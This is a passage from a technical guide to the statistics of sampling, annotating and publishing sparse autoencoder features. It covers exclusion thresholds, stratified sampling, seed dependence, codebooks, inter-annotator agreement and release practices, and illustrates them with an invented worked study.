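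Each exclusion needs a threshold that a program can apply. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* excluded features that never activated in 100,000 inputs, and did not count them when calculating the percentage of interpretable features. Its average of 80% for GPT-2 Small is therefore a percentage of live features. If 30% of a dictionary were dead, 80% of the live features would be only 56% of the whole dictionary. The percentage of live features is more useful to someone who plans to work with those features, while the percentage of the whole dictionary is more useful for judging how well the training used the dictionary's capacity.

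Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on how much text is tested. If a feature activates at random on one token in a million, it has a 90% chance of never activating over 100,000 tokens. Over 10 million tokens, the amount Templeton and colleagues used, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. A rule should also state whether an "input" is one token or a passage of several hundred.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. The similarities fall into two well-separated groups, so the exact cut-off makes little difference. But the test doesn't use any text, so a feature could pass it without activating anywhere in a text sample. Two studies of "live features" may therefore cover different sets of features if they define the term differently.

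Researchers often have to exclude rare features for practical reasons. A feature that activates on one token in a million will yield only about ten texts from 10 million tokens, too few for a dashboard that shows 20. Researchers can run more text through the model or accept that their results cover few of the narrowest features.

Very frequent features are few, but they can account for a disproportionate share of a dictionary's activity. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 live features, an average of 50 features are active per token, and ten features are each active on half of all tokens. Those ten are 0.1% of the features but contribute an average of 5 of the 50 activations per token, or 10%.

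Near-duplicates are harder to define. When Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several dictionaries, they treated two features as duplicates if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two Pythia features that activate around "the" and around "whose" have a similarity of 0.74, so they would count as duplicates even though they rarely activate on the same text.

The order in which features are compared can also affect which ones are kept. Suppose features A and B have a similarity of 0.75, B and C also have 0.75, and A and C have 0.5, and that only the pairs at 0.75 count as duplicates. A program that keeps each feature unless it duplicates one already kept will keep A and C if it starts with A, but only B if it starts with B.

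### Exclusions that depend on the answer

Researchers can apply a rule based on activation frequency before anyone judges a feature. The rule narrows the population, but a random sample of the remaining features still gives an unbiased result for them. A rule that depends on the annotators' answers biases the result even for the features that remain.

Case B from earlier shows how large the effect can be. Two annotators both said Yes to 42 of 100 features, both said No to 42, and split on 16. The results depend on which features the study keeps:

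| Features kept | Number | Share of Yes answers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 50% | 84% | 0.68 |
| All except those that both called uninterpretable | 58 | 86% | 72% | −0.16 |
| Only those that both called interpretable | 42 | 100% | 100% | Undefined |

Filtering by automated score has a weaker version of the same problem, because the scores are related to human judgments. Suppose 60% of features are clear to people, and a filter keeps 80% of the clear ones and 30% of the rest. Then 80% of the features that pass the filter will be clear. The filter helps people find good features to study, but the 80% figure overstates the share of clear features in the whole dictionary.

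In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) called features "interpretable" if they passed a filter based on activation strength, without anyone having judged what they meant. Their autoencoder reads each token's activations from whichever layer matters most to the model's next prediction. They ran it and several other types of autoencoder on 10 million tokens and kept features that had activations above 15 and at least four activating contexts. They then drew 100 of the kept features per method at random, and the language model GPT-4o scored each from 1 to 5 for how consistent its activating texts were.

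| Autoencoder | Features kept, out of 16,384 | Share kept | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 5,319 | 32% | 4.44 |
| RouteSAE | 2,784 | 17% | 4.25 |
| TopK | 2,916 | 18% | 4.15 |

Hardly any of the excluded features were dead. In ScopeSAE's dictionary 99.8% of features activated at least once, and in TopK's 97.0% did. The scores therefore cover only a strongly activating minority of the live features. If 90% of the 5,319 scored ScopeSAE features were clear, the clear share of the whole dictionary could be anywhere from 29% to 97%, depending on how many of the excluded features are clear.

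The filter probably did not cause ScopeSAE's higher scores. If features with stronger activations tend to be clearer, the filter favoured the other methods, because it kept a smaller share of their features. The counts of "interpretable" features are less reliable, because the size of a feature's activations depends partly on how each method scales its inputs. A cut-off of 15 could therefore be stricter for one autoencoder than for another.

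Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of human annotators on 100 randomly sampled features, and the scores matched exactly for 91. If those features came from the filtered pool, this agreement would be less impressive, because average scores in that pool were above 4 and left little room for disagreement.

### Leaving out the middle

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured agreement only on features at the two extremes. They classify features from the model's weights, without running any text. One version of their method looks at the ten output tokens that a feature promotes most. The feature counts as "semantic" if it passes three thresholds:

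- the tokens have similar spellings;
- the model represents the tokens with similar vectors;
- the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens, not spread evenly over the top 100.

The validation of this classification used Llama 3 70B to label whether each feature's top five tokens expressed one meaning. In each layer tested, it covered 1,000 features that had passed all three thresholds and 1,000 that had failed all three. The average kappa between the model's labels and the classification was 0.83. The test left out features that passed only one or two thresholds, which are probably the hardest to judge.

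Liu and Deng set the threshold for each of the three scores at its median in one layer. On Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlations between the scores were roughly 0.5 to 0.7. If the scores were jointly normal with correlations of about 0.6, about 43% of the features in that layer would pass only one or two of the three thresholds.

Suppose the judge agrees with the classification on 92% of the features at either extreme and answers Yes for half of the features in the middle, which are all classified as "not semantic". Kappa would then be 0.84 for equal samples from the two extremes, but only 0.48 for a random sample of the whole layer. Comparing extremes is a reasonable way to show that the thresholds capture something a reader would recognise, but it overstates agreement on a typical feature.

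Liu and Deng show how other thresholds would have changed their results. With all three thresholds set at the median, an average of 26% of features per layer in Gemma 2 9B passed all three. Moving the thresholds to the 40th percentile raises this to 34%, and moving them to the 60th lowers it to 19%. The ranking of layers by their share of semantic features hardly changes, with a rank correlation of at least 0.99. The study is therefore better evidence of how layers rank than of how many semantic features they have.

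### Drawing the sample

A simple way to make a random draw repeatable is to sort the frame by index number and shuffle it with a random number generator that starts from a published seed. Annotators then work through the shuffled list in order. If the study later needs more features, they continue down the list. Researchers should publish the index numbers as well, because different software can produce different orders from the same seed. (This sampling seed has nothing to do with the training seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights.)

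Researchers also need to fix the random seed before anyone looks at a dashboard. Suppose 80% of features are clear. A team that draws 20 samples of 30 features and publishes the best one will report that about 92% are clear, on average, and anyone who uses its published seed will get the same sample. Taking the seed from a number the team can't control, such as the next national lottery result, makes it harder to choose a favorable sample.

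Features may still drop out after the draw. A dashboard that fails to load is a fair reason to move to the next feature on the list, but an unclear dashboard is not. A study should report how many features it lost at each step.

Liu and Deng report how many features remained in an experiment in which they switched features off. They drew 100 semantic features per layer, then looked for a non-semantic partner for each that had a decoder direction of similar length and was active at the same place in the same text. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found partners for 92 features in layer 16 but only 51 in layer 30, so the layer 30 result covers about half the features drawn.

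### Stratified samples and weights

A simple random sample may contain very few features of some kinds. Stratified sampling divides the sampling frame into groups, called strata, and draws a set number of features from each. Layer and activation frequency are useful for defining strata because both are known before annotation and are often related to how clear a feature is.

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 live features, and annotators judge 40 from each of three frequency groups:

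| Group | Features in the dictionary | Share of the dictionary | Clear, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 6,000 | 60% | 20 (50%) |
| Medium | 3,500 | 35% | 28 (70%) |
| Frequent | 500 | 5% | 36 (90%) |

Annotators found 84 of the 120 features clear, or 70%, but this overstates the share in the dictionary because a third of the sample came from a group that contains only 5% of the features. To correct for this, researchers weight each group's result $\hat p_h$ by its share of the frame, $W_h$:

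$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h = 0.60 \times 0.50 + 0.35 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.59$$

The standard error, with $n_h$ features sampled from group $h$, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

This comes to 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for a simple random sample of 120. The equal groups make the estimate for the whole dictionary somewhat less precise, but a simple random sample would have included only about six frequent features, too few for a useful estimate about them.

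A different set of weights answers a different question. Suppose rare, medium and frequent features are active on 0.01%, 0.1% and 2% of tokens. An average token then activates 0.6 rare features, 3.5 medium ones and 10 frequent ones. If frequency is unrelated to clarity within each group, the share of activations that come from clear features is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.50 + 3.5 \times 0.70 + 10 \times 0.90}{0.6 + 3.5 + 10} = 0.83$$

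59% of the features are clear, but clear features produce 83% of the activations. A paper could correctly report either number, as long as it specifies which one.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* stratified its sample by layer, taking 30 features from each, so every layer counts equally in its overall figure of 80%. This figure is the share of all live features only if every layer has the same number of them. If the six layers with the lowest percentages had twice as many live features as the other six, the share would be 77%.

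### How many features to annotate

The usual sample size formula for estimating a percentage is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected share and $E$ is the margin of error at 95% confidence. Researchers who don't know $p$ can use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires about 96 features and a margin of 5 points about 385. Halving the margin takes four times as many features.

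The size of the dictionary makes little difference to the sample size needed. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points, the correction for finite populations reduces the sample from 385 to 376 in a dictionary of 16,384 features, and it is negligible in one with 34 million. Estimating each layer or frequency group separately increases the work more, because each group then needs a full sample.

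With 30 features, the uncertainty is large. If 24 of them are clear, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 90%. This is the Wilson interval, which contains every true share that would put the observed 80% within 1.96 standard errors:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 30$ and $z = 1.96$. The interval is lopsided because a share can't exceed 100%. The attention-output study uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which guarantees at least 95% coverage and so gives a wider interval of 61.4% to 92.3% for the same result.

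A sample of 30 features per layer is enough to distinguish the study's extremes, such as layer 4, where 97% of features were interpretable, and layer 8, where 60% were. The 20-point difference between layer 8 and layer 5, where 80% were interpretable, has a standard error of about 12 points, so samples of this size can't reliably distinguish those two layers.

A random sample can also limit how common a type of feature could be, even if the sample contains none of that type. If none of 100 randomly drawn features responds to deception, researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the features in the frame do. A frame of 16,384 features could still contain several hundred that respond to deception.

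### When the dictionary changes

A team that follows all these rules on a retrained dictionary may still end up with different features. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 3450 in one run is generally unrelated to feature 3450 in a run with a different training seed. Researchers can look for a similar direction in the new dictionary, but often there isn't one.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared autoencoders that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. They matched the features of two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

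By this measure, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, so if a team annotated 100 random features from one, only about 30 would have a counterpart in the other. Dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose trained nine of these Pythia dictionaries and found that about 35% of the features in a given one appeared in none of the others.

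The 30% figure depends on how the autoencoders were built and trained. Overlap was lower in larger dictionaries and in those with more features active at once, and higher after longer training. It was higher for ReLU and gated autoencoders than for TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared.

The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched the reference under the same strict definition rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations almost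 as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same features.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% also reached a similarity of 0.7. Without the similarity requirement, paired features can have quite different meanings. In one published example, the partner of a feature for medical topics responded to mathematical expressions and code.

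Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights. If they did, independent seeds would probably have produced less overlap between the dictionaries.

Shared starting weights may have affected other comparisons too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suggest that an earlier study probably depended on this when it succeeded in matching features between neighbouring layers. *Aligned Training* (2026), which presents a method for making dictionaries from different seeds more similar, attributes the stability gains claimed for a rival method to shared starting weights. Researchers who claim that features recur should therefore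 state whether their runs started from different weights.

### Freezing the dictionary or requiring recurrence

Researchers can deal with seed dependence in two main ways. They can use one dictionary, publish its exact weights and limit their claims to it, or they can train several dictionaries with different seeds and keep only the features that recur.

Freezing the dictionary makes the set of features exactly repeatable with little effort, and it is enough for many purposes. For example, if switching off a feature makes a classifier stop using gender, the result is real even if another training run would not have found that feature. But freezing doesn't show which features would appear again in another run. A paper that reports "the model has 14 features for legal language" needs more evidence, since training with another seed might produce 9 or 20.

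The study of 96 autoencoders shows which features a recurrence rule would remove. For each feature in one dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match, meaning a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. Most features recurred in nearly all the dictionaries or in almost none.

| | Stable features (in at least 95% of the other dictionaries) | Unstable features (in at most 5%) |
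|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens on which a feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Automated explanations that mention a "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Automated explanations that mention a "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

A rule that keeps only recurring features would remove many that respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Recurring features also had higher automated scores, so the rule would make the remaining set look more interpretable. It doesn't depend on the annotators' answers, but it affects the results in a similar way to a filter for clarity. A study that uses it should say that its results apply to recurring features.

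Individually, the removed features appear to have little effect on the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are less active, and switching off the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions. But the unstable features are not just noise, since those from different dictionaries lie in much the same region of activation space. This suggests that each training run divides up that region in its own way.

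A recurrence rule would remove some features that are easy to understand. One of Paulo and Belrose's examples responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 on detection, but the feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. Dropping this example would make the set of features more repeatable but lose one that is clear and correctly labelled.

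Most teams can't train 96 autoencoders, but a few extra runs are enough to identify the least stable features. If a rule requires a match in all four of the extra dictionaries, a feature that recurs 95% of the time has an 81% chance of passing, one that recurs half the time has a 6% chance, and one that recurs 5% of the time almost never passes. This rule would wrongly remove about a fifth of the features that recur 95% of the time, so a team might prefer to require three matches out of four.

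Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often, then trained them briefly. The resulting dictionaries reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. A team could publish and freeze one of these dictionaries, but the extra training made some features less stable, so researchers would need to measure recurrence again afterwards.

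It takes less work to sample from an ordinary frozen dictionary and record how many other runs contain a match for each feature. Suppose 75 of 100 sampled features recur in other runs, and annotators find 50 of those 75 clear, along with 10 of the other 25. The study can then report that 60% of the features in this dictionary are clear, and 67% of those that recur, without removing any features from the published set.

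## Labelling, resolving disagreements and publishing the set

Suppose a team wants to know what share of a dictionary's 16,384 features are clear to trained readers, and to publish labels that others can use. A program removes 1,484 features that never activated on 10 million tokens and 2,900 with fewer than 25 activating texts, leaving a sampling frame of 12,000. The team shuffles these with a published seed, then uses the first 60 for pilots and the next 200 as the main sample. It leaves the following 50 unopened for a later test.

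Annotators see 20 activating texts for each feature, sampled from its full activation range. The team holds back ten more texts to test the labels. Five of these activate the feature, and five activate only the most similar feature in the dictionary.

### Writing the codebook

A codebook is the set of written instructions that annotators follow. Content analysis, the branch of social science that sorts texts into categories and counts them, depends on such instructions. The team's codebook has five parts:

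| Part | Instruction to annotators |
|---|---|
| Definition | Answer "Clear" if one description fits the highlighted tokens in at least 16 of the 20 texts. |
| Positive case | In 19 texts, the highlighted token is a plural noun in an algebra problem. Answer "Clear". |
| Borderline case | Twelve texts mention Socrates and eight mention Los Angeles. Answer "Not clear" and describe both patterns. |
| Generality | Write the narrowest description that fits the matching texts, but include a restriction only if at least ten texts show it and none of the matching texts breaks it. |
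| "Cannot tell" | Use this only if you can't judge the texts, for example because you don't read the language. If you can read them but find no pattern, answer "Not clear". |

The generality rule is meant to prevent labels that are too broad or too narrow. Suppose a feature responds to all plural nouns, and 30% of the plural nouns in the corpus are animals. Three texts that activate the feature would all show animals by chance 2.7% of the time, so labelling it "plural animals" from three texts would be risky. With ten texts, this would happen only about once in 170,000 times.

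*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it, to discourage broad labels. With 101 features labelled "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would fall to 0.009. But a writer could avoid the penalty by rewording the label as "nouns in the plural". The paper also proposes testing whether a label separates a feature from similar ones, which is harder to evade. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, this test takes about 32 times as many judgments as an ordinary score. The team's version uses five texts from one similar feature, so it takes fewer judgments.

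Borderline cases matter because even careful definitions overlap. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) defines 11 categories for features of image models. One of its features responds to the foreheads of various animals. An annotator could choose "Object", whose definition gives a dog's nose as an example, or "Semantic", which covers consistent high-level concepts. A category can also be too broad to be useful. In Zeng and colleagues' rubric, one type covers punctuation, function words and noise, so a feature for semicolons and a feature with no pattern get the same type and differ only in a separate score from 1 to 5.

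### Pilots, a public plan and blinding

Annotators can disagree even when they use a detailed codebook. In *CALICO* (2026), two people used an expert codebook to judge how much users disclosed about themselves to companion chatbots. They agreed on 67.4% of messages when rating the level of disclosure and 34.8% when rating intimacy.

A pilot can reveal such problems early. In the invented study, two annotators agree on 20 of the first 30 pilot features. Six of their ten disagreements involve features with two unrelated patterns, so the team adds the borderline case about Socrates and Los Angeles. The annotators then agree on 25 of the other 30 pilot features. The rise from 67% to 83% has a standard error of about 11 points and could be due to chance. The team still stops revising, because no new type of disagreement appears. It leaves all 60 pilot features out of the results because the annotators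 have discussed them and the codebook now fits them unusually well.

Some projects also test their annotators. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents, required each of its 32 annotators to score 95% on a 100-item test. All passed, but pairs of annotators still disagreed about the main category for 12 of the 118 studies surveyed. A similar test for sparse autoencoder features would have to have annotators predict activations rather than rate clarity.

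The team then preregisters the study by filing a dated public plan, ideally after the pilots and before anyone opens a dashboard from the main sample. The plan fixes the exclusions, the sample size, the codebook, the agreement coefficient and the method for settling disagreements. If the dashboards are already public, the team can't prove that nobody looked at them first, but drawing the sample with a random seed that the team couldn't control makes looking early less useful.

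Exploratory work doesn't need a plan if researchers describe it as exploratory. For a figure in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), the author chose the two highest-scoring features for each of four classes of examples. The paper calls this an in-sample exploration and reports no p-values for it.

Blinding keeps annotators' expectations from influencing their answers. Raters in the vision transformer study judged 640 dashboards per layer, drawn from both features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The invented study mixes its 200 features with 50 from an autoencoder trained on a random network. It also hides index numbers, automated explanations and the other annotator's answers. Researchers evaluating explanations can't hide them, but they can hide each one's score, as in *From Input to Output*.

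Dashboards may still reveal which network a feature came from. At the end, the team shows each annotator 25 features from each network and asks which network each feature came from. An annotator who guesses at random has less than a 1% chance of getting 34 or more of the 50 right. A score that high doesn't always mean the blinding failed, because annotators may have guessed from how clear the features were, which is what the study measures.

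### Two sets of answers before any discussion

Both annotators judge all 250 features in different random orders, so that tiredness doesn't affect the same features for both. The software locks their answers before they can compare them. Their answers for the 200 features in the main sample are:

| | B: Clear | B: Not clear | B: Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Clear** | 104 | 14 | 2 |
| **A: Not clear** | 18 | 44 | 4 |
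| **A: Cannot tell** | 4 | 4 | 6 |

They agree on 154 features, or 77%, with a kappa of 0.55. The team has to calculate these figures before any discussion, because annotators who talk until they agree will always reach 100%.

How the team treats "Cannot tell" answers also affects the result. Dropping the 20 features for which either annotator gave that answer raises agreement to 82% and kappa to 0.60. *Protection Is Not One Event* states that it leaves "not reported" answers out of weighted kappa but includes them in raw agreement.

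To check whether the annotators also agree on meanings, a third person compares the two labels for each of the 104 features that both annotators called clear, without knowing who wrote them. This person judges 61 pairs to be the same, 22 to differ only in breadth, 12 to overlap and 9 to be different. Both annotators call 52% of the sample clear, but they give the same meaning for only 31%.

### Settling the 46 disagreements

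| Method | What it loses | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Minority answers, including correct ones | Three or more people answer a simple question with a right answer |
| Discussion | The independence of the final answers | One person may have missed something in the texts |
| A third annotator decides | Any check on the answers that the first two share | Disagreements are few and the third person has relevant expertise |
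| A probabilistic model | Simplicity, and accuracy if its assumptions are wrong | Many people judge many items that have right answers |
| Publishing every answer | A single label that is ready to use | Almost any study, alongside one of the other methods |

The choice of method can change the main result. Of the 46 disagreements, 38 are between "Clear" and another answer, so the share of clear features could be from 52% to 71%. A lenient third annotator who labels 28 of the 38 "Clear" would make it 66%, and a strict one who labels 10 "Clear" would make it 57%. This 9-point gap is more than twice the standard error from sampling 200 features, which is about 3.5 points. The team therefore gives the third annotator the 46 disputed features and 30 on which the first two annotators agreed, without saying which are which. This shows how strict the third annotator is and may reveal mistakes that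 the first two share.

Discussing disagreements works best when annotators can point to evidence. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), two annotators classified errors that language models make when repairing software. Their initial kappa was 0.82 for errors in the repairs but only 0.49 for errors in understanding the problem. They resolved their disagreements by meeting in person with two other authors, who had over nine and over fifteen years of research experience. Experienced colleagues can help, but an annotator may defer to them, and the final label doesn't show which happened.

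Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that majority votes can contradict each other when different people judge different items. If two features each respond to two unrelated things, a lenient group might call one clear while a strict group rejects the other. Readers would mistake the groups' different standards for a difference between the features.

Probabilistic models try to allow for such differences between annotators. In the best-known model, from 1979, Dawid and Skene gave each annotator a separate error rate for each possible true answer. A program starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It uses this guess to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses those rates to update the probable answers, and repeats until the values settle. Chew and colleagues explain that a later model, GLAD, also estimates how difficult each item is.

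Two annotators are too few for the Dawid-Skene model. With Yes/No answers, they produce four counts, which give three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the share of items whose true answer is Yes and two error rates per annotator. Three annotators produce seven independent proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough to fit the model but leaves no data to test its assumption that their errors are independent. The model also assumes that a true answer exists, which is doubtful when the question is whether a feature is clear enough.

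Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used a simpler model for a task with right answers. Crowdworkers said whether a concept, such as a lizard, appeared in an image, and were wrong about 13% of the time. If the concept appears in 1% of images and two workers both say it is present, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.87^2}{0.01 \times 0.87^2 + 0.99 \times 0.13^2} = 0.31$$

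A majority vote would record the concept as present, even though it is probably absent.

Oikarinen and colleagues got more accurate results by replacing the fixed 1% with an estimate for each image from SigLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. However, the best-performing explanation method in their study had also learned from SigLIP. On a vision transformer, its lead over a method called DnD was 0.08 with the fixed 1% and 0.15 with SigLIP's estimates. It came first either way, but using SigLIP for both steps may have exaggerated its lead. A language model that helps settle disagreements about labels it wrote could cause the same problem.

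### Raising agreement by changing the rules

If the team merged "Not clear" with "Cannot tell", agreement would rise from 77% to 81% and kappa from 0.55 to 0.60 without anyone changing an answer. Merging categories can never lower raw agreement.

A new rule can have a similar effect on free-text labels. Suppose the team notices that 22 pairs of labels differ only in breadth, so it tells annotators to always write the broader description. When they relabel the same 104 features, 83 pairs match instead of 61. The annotators may remember the discussion, or the rule may make them write similar labels whether or not they are accurate.

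The 50 unopened features can help separate these explanations. Four new annotators, who have seen none of the earlier features, write a description for each of the 50. Two use the original codebook and two use the revised one. Other readers then use each description to predict which of the ten held-back texts activate the feature. With the revised codebook, the share of label pairs that match rises from 58% to 76%, but the share of correct predictions falls from 81% to 70%.

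Agreement is higher even with new people and new features, so memory probably doesn't fully explain the increase. (With 50 features, the 18-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so a larger reserve would be better.) But the labels have become less informative. An annotator who would have written "plural nouns in algebra" now writes "plural nouns", which also fits texts that activate only the similar feature. If the new rule had cleared up a real confusion, predictions should have stayed as accurate or improved. The team keeps the original codebook and reports the experiment as a change from its plan.

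Researchers need new data to make this distinction. The codebook in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* came from categories that the two annotators had already used on the data. The initial kappas therefore measure agreement on the cases that shaped the codebook, and agreement on new cases could be lower.

### What to publish

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes that researchers document machine learning data by answering a list of questions. The questions fall under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing/cleaning/labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). Those about labelling include whether the dataset's creators saved the raw data and whether their labelling software is available. For a set of annotated features, the raw data should include each annotator's first answers.

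The team in the invented study publishes:

- **The dictionary:** its exact name and version, with a checksum. For its own dictionary, the paper on falsehood and impossibility gives the full name of the autoencoder and the version of the software that ran it.
- **The frame and sample:** all 16,384 index numbers, each with a reason for exclusion or a position in the shuffled list, along with the sampling code and seed. The team does the same for the random network's dictionary.
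- **The texts:** the 20 shown and 10 held back for each feature, with activation strengths. If copyright or privacy prevents this, the team gives their positions in a public corpus.
- **The answers:** all 500 judgments from the main round, the pilot answers, the third annotator's decisions and the final labels, with an anonymous code for each person.
- **The annotators:** their training, languages, pay and any involvement in the study. Jin and colleagues, for example, report that their annotators had high-school-level English, which could matter for features that respond to subtle differences in wording.
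- **The codebook and plan:** every version with its date, and a list of changes. If a replacement annotator judged the last 40 features, the list should mention it.

Individual answers matter because summaries can hide disagreement. Zeng and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o to sort 100 features into four types. People assigned 31%, 42%, 8% and 19% of the features to these types, and GPT-4o assigned 33%, 38%, 6% and 23%. These shares are similar, but the people and GPT-4o could have agreed on as many as 94 features or on none.

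*Protection Is Not One Event* comes with a more useful release. It includes 8,024 rows of labels, exactly the number needed for two answers to each of 34 questions about 118 studies, and a script that recalculates the agreement figures from them. The following table compares two sets of feature annotations, as their papers describe them. The first is the *Sparse Feature Circuits* set that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* reanalyses. The second is from the vision transformer study, whose paper states that the labels, code and autoencoder weights will be published.

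| | *Sparse Feature Circuits* labels | Vision transformer labels |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 722 after cleaning, from two language models | About 6,600, from three image models |
| Choice of features | Mostly related to grammar, judging by the labels | 200 per layer |
| Location of each feature | Layer and model component | Model and layer |
| Answers per feature | One short label, with notes on 70 features | A label and a category, refined by cross-checking |
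| Annotators | One expert author | The authors (16 paid non-experts only rated interpretability) |

Users can't calculate agreement between annotators from either set of final labels, because the first has only one person's labels and the second would require the labels from before the cross-checking. A list of exclusions would also help with both sets. It could explain why 24 entries are missing from the reanalysis of the first, and why the second's 6,600 features, at 200 per layer, cover only 11 layers per model when the models have 12.

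### When a second annotator is worth the cost

If each judgment takes three minutes, the invented study's 500 main judgments take 25 hours. The pilots add 6 hours, the third annotator about 4, and the test on new features 10. These 45 hours cost about $1,800 at $40 an hour, not counting the comparison of labels or the predictions. Having two people judge all 12,000 features in the frame would take 1,200 hours and cost $48,000.

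Simpler questions are much cheaper. Oikarinen and colleagues paid $0.004 for each judgment of an image, one five-hundredth of the $2 in this example. Even so, having three people judge every image for one explanation of one neuron would have cost about $600. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives cost as a main reason crowdsourced studies show people only highly activating inputs, which can't reveal that an explanation is too broad.

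Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost to $0.72 per explanation by showing two people 90 images each. They estimate that choosing more informative images cut the cost about 30-fold, and that combining the answers with SigLIP's estimates cut it another fivefold. For most budgets, two people per image gave the best results with the fixed 1% estimate, but one was enough with SigLIP's estimates. For tasks with right answers, researchers may therefore gain more from choosing better test inputs than from adding annotators.

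A second annotator is most useful for claims that depend on a personal standard, such as "60% of these features are interpretable". That annotator can judge a random sample of the features. If annotator B judged 60 of the 200 features, the standard error of the agreement rate would rise from 3.0 to about 5.4 percentage points, and the team would save seven hours. A blinded comparison of two dictionaries can also rely mainly on one judgment per feature if the same people rate both dictionaries.

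Double annotation of every feature makes sense when the labels are the main product, as in a published set for testing automated explanations. For a claim about a single feature, such as one that researchers want to switch off in a classifier, testing the feature on new texts and measuring its effect on the output is usually a better use of time than getting a second opinion. Researchers who only want to find candidates for further study can start with a single label from a person or a language model, because later tests can correct it.
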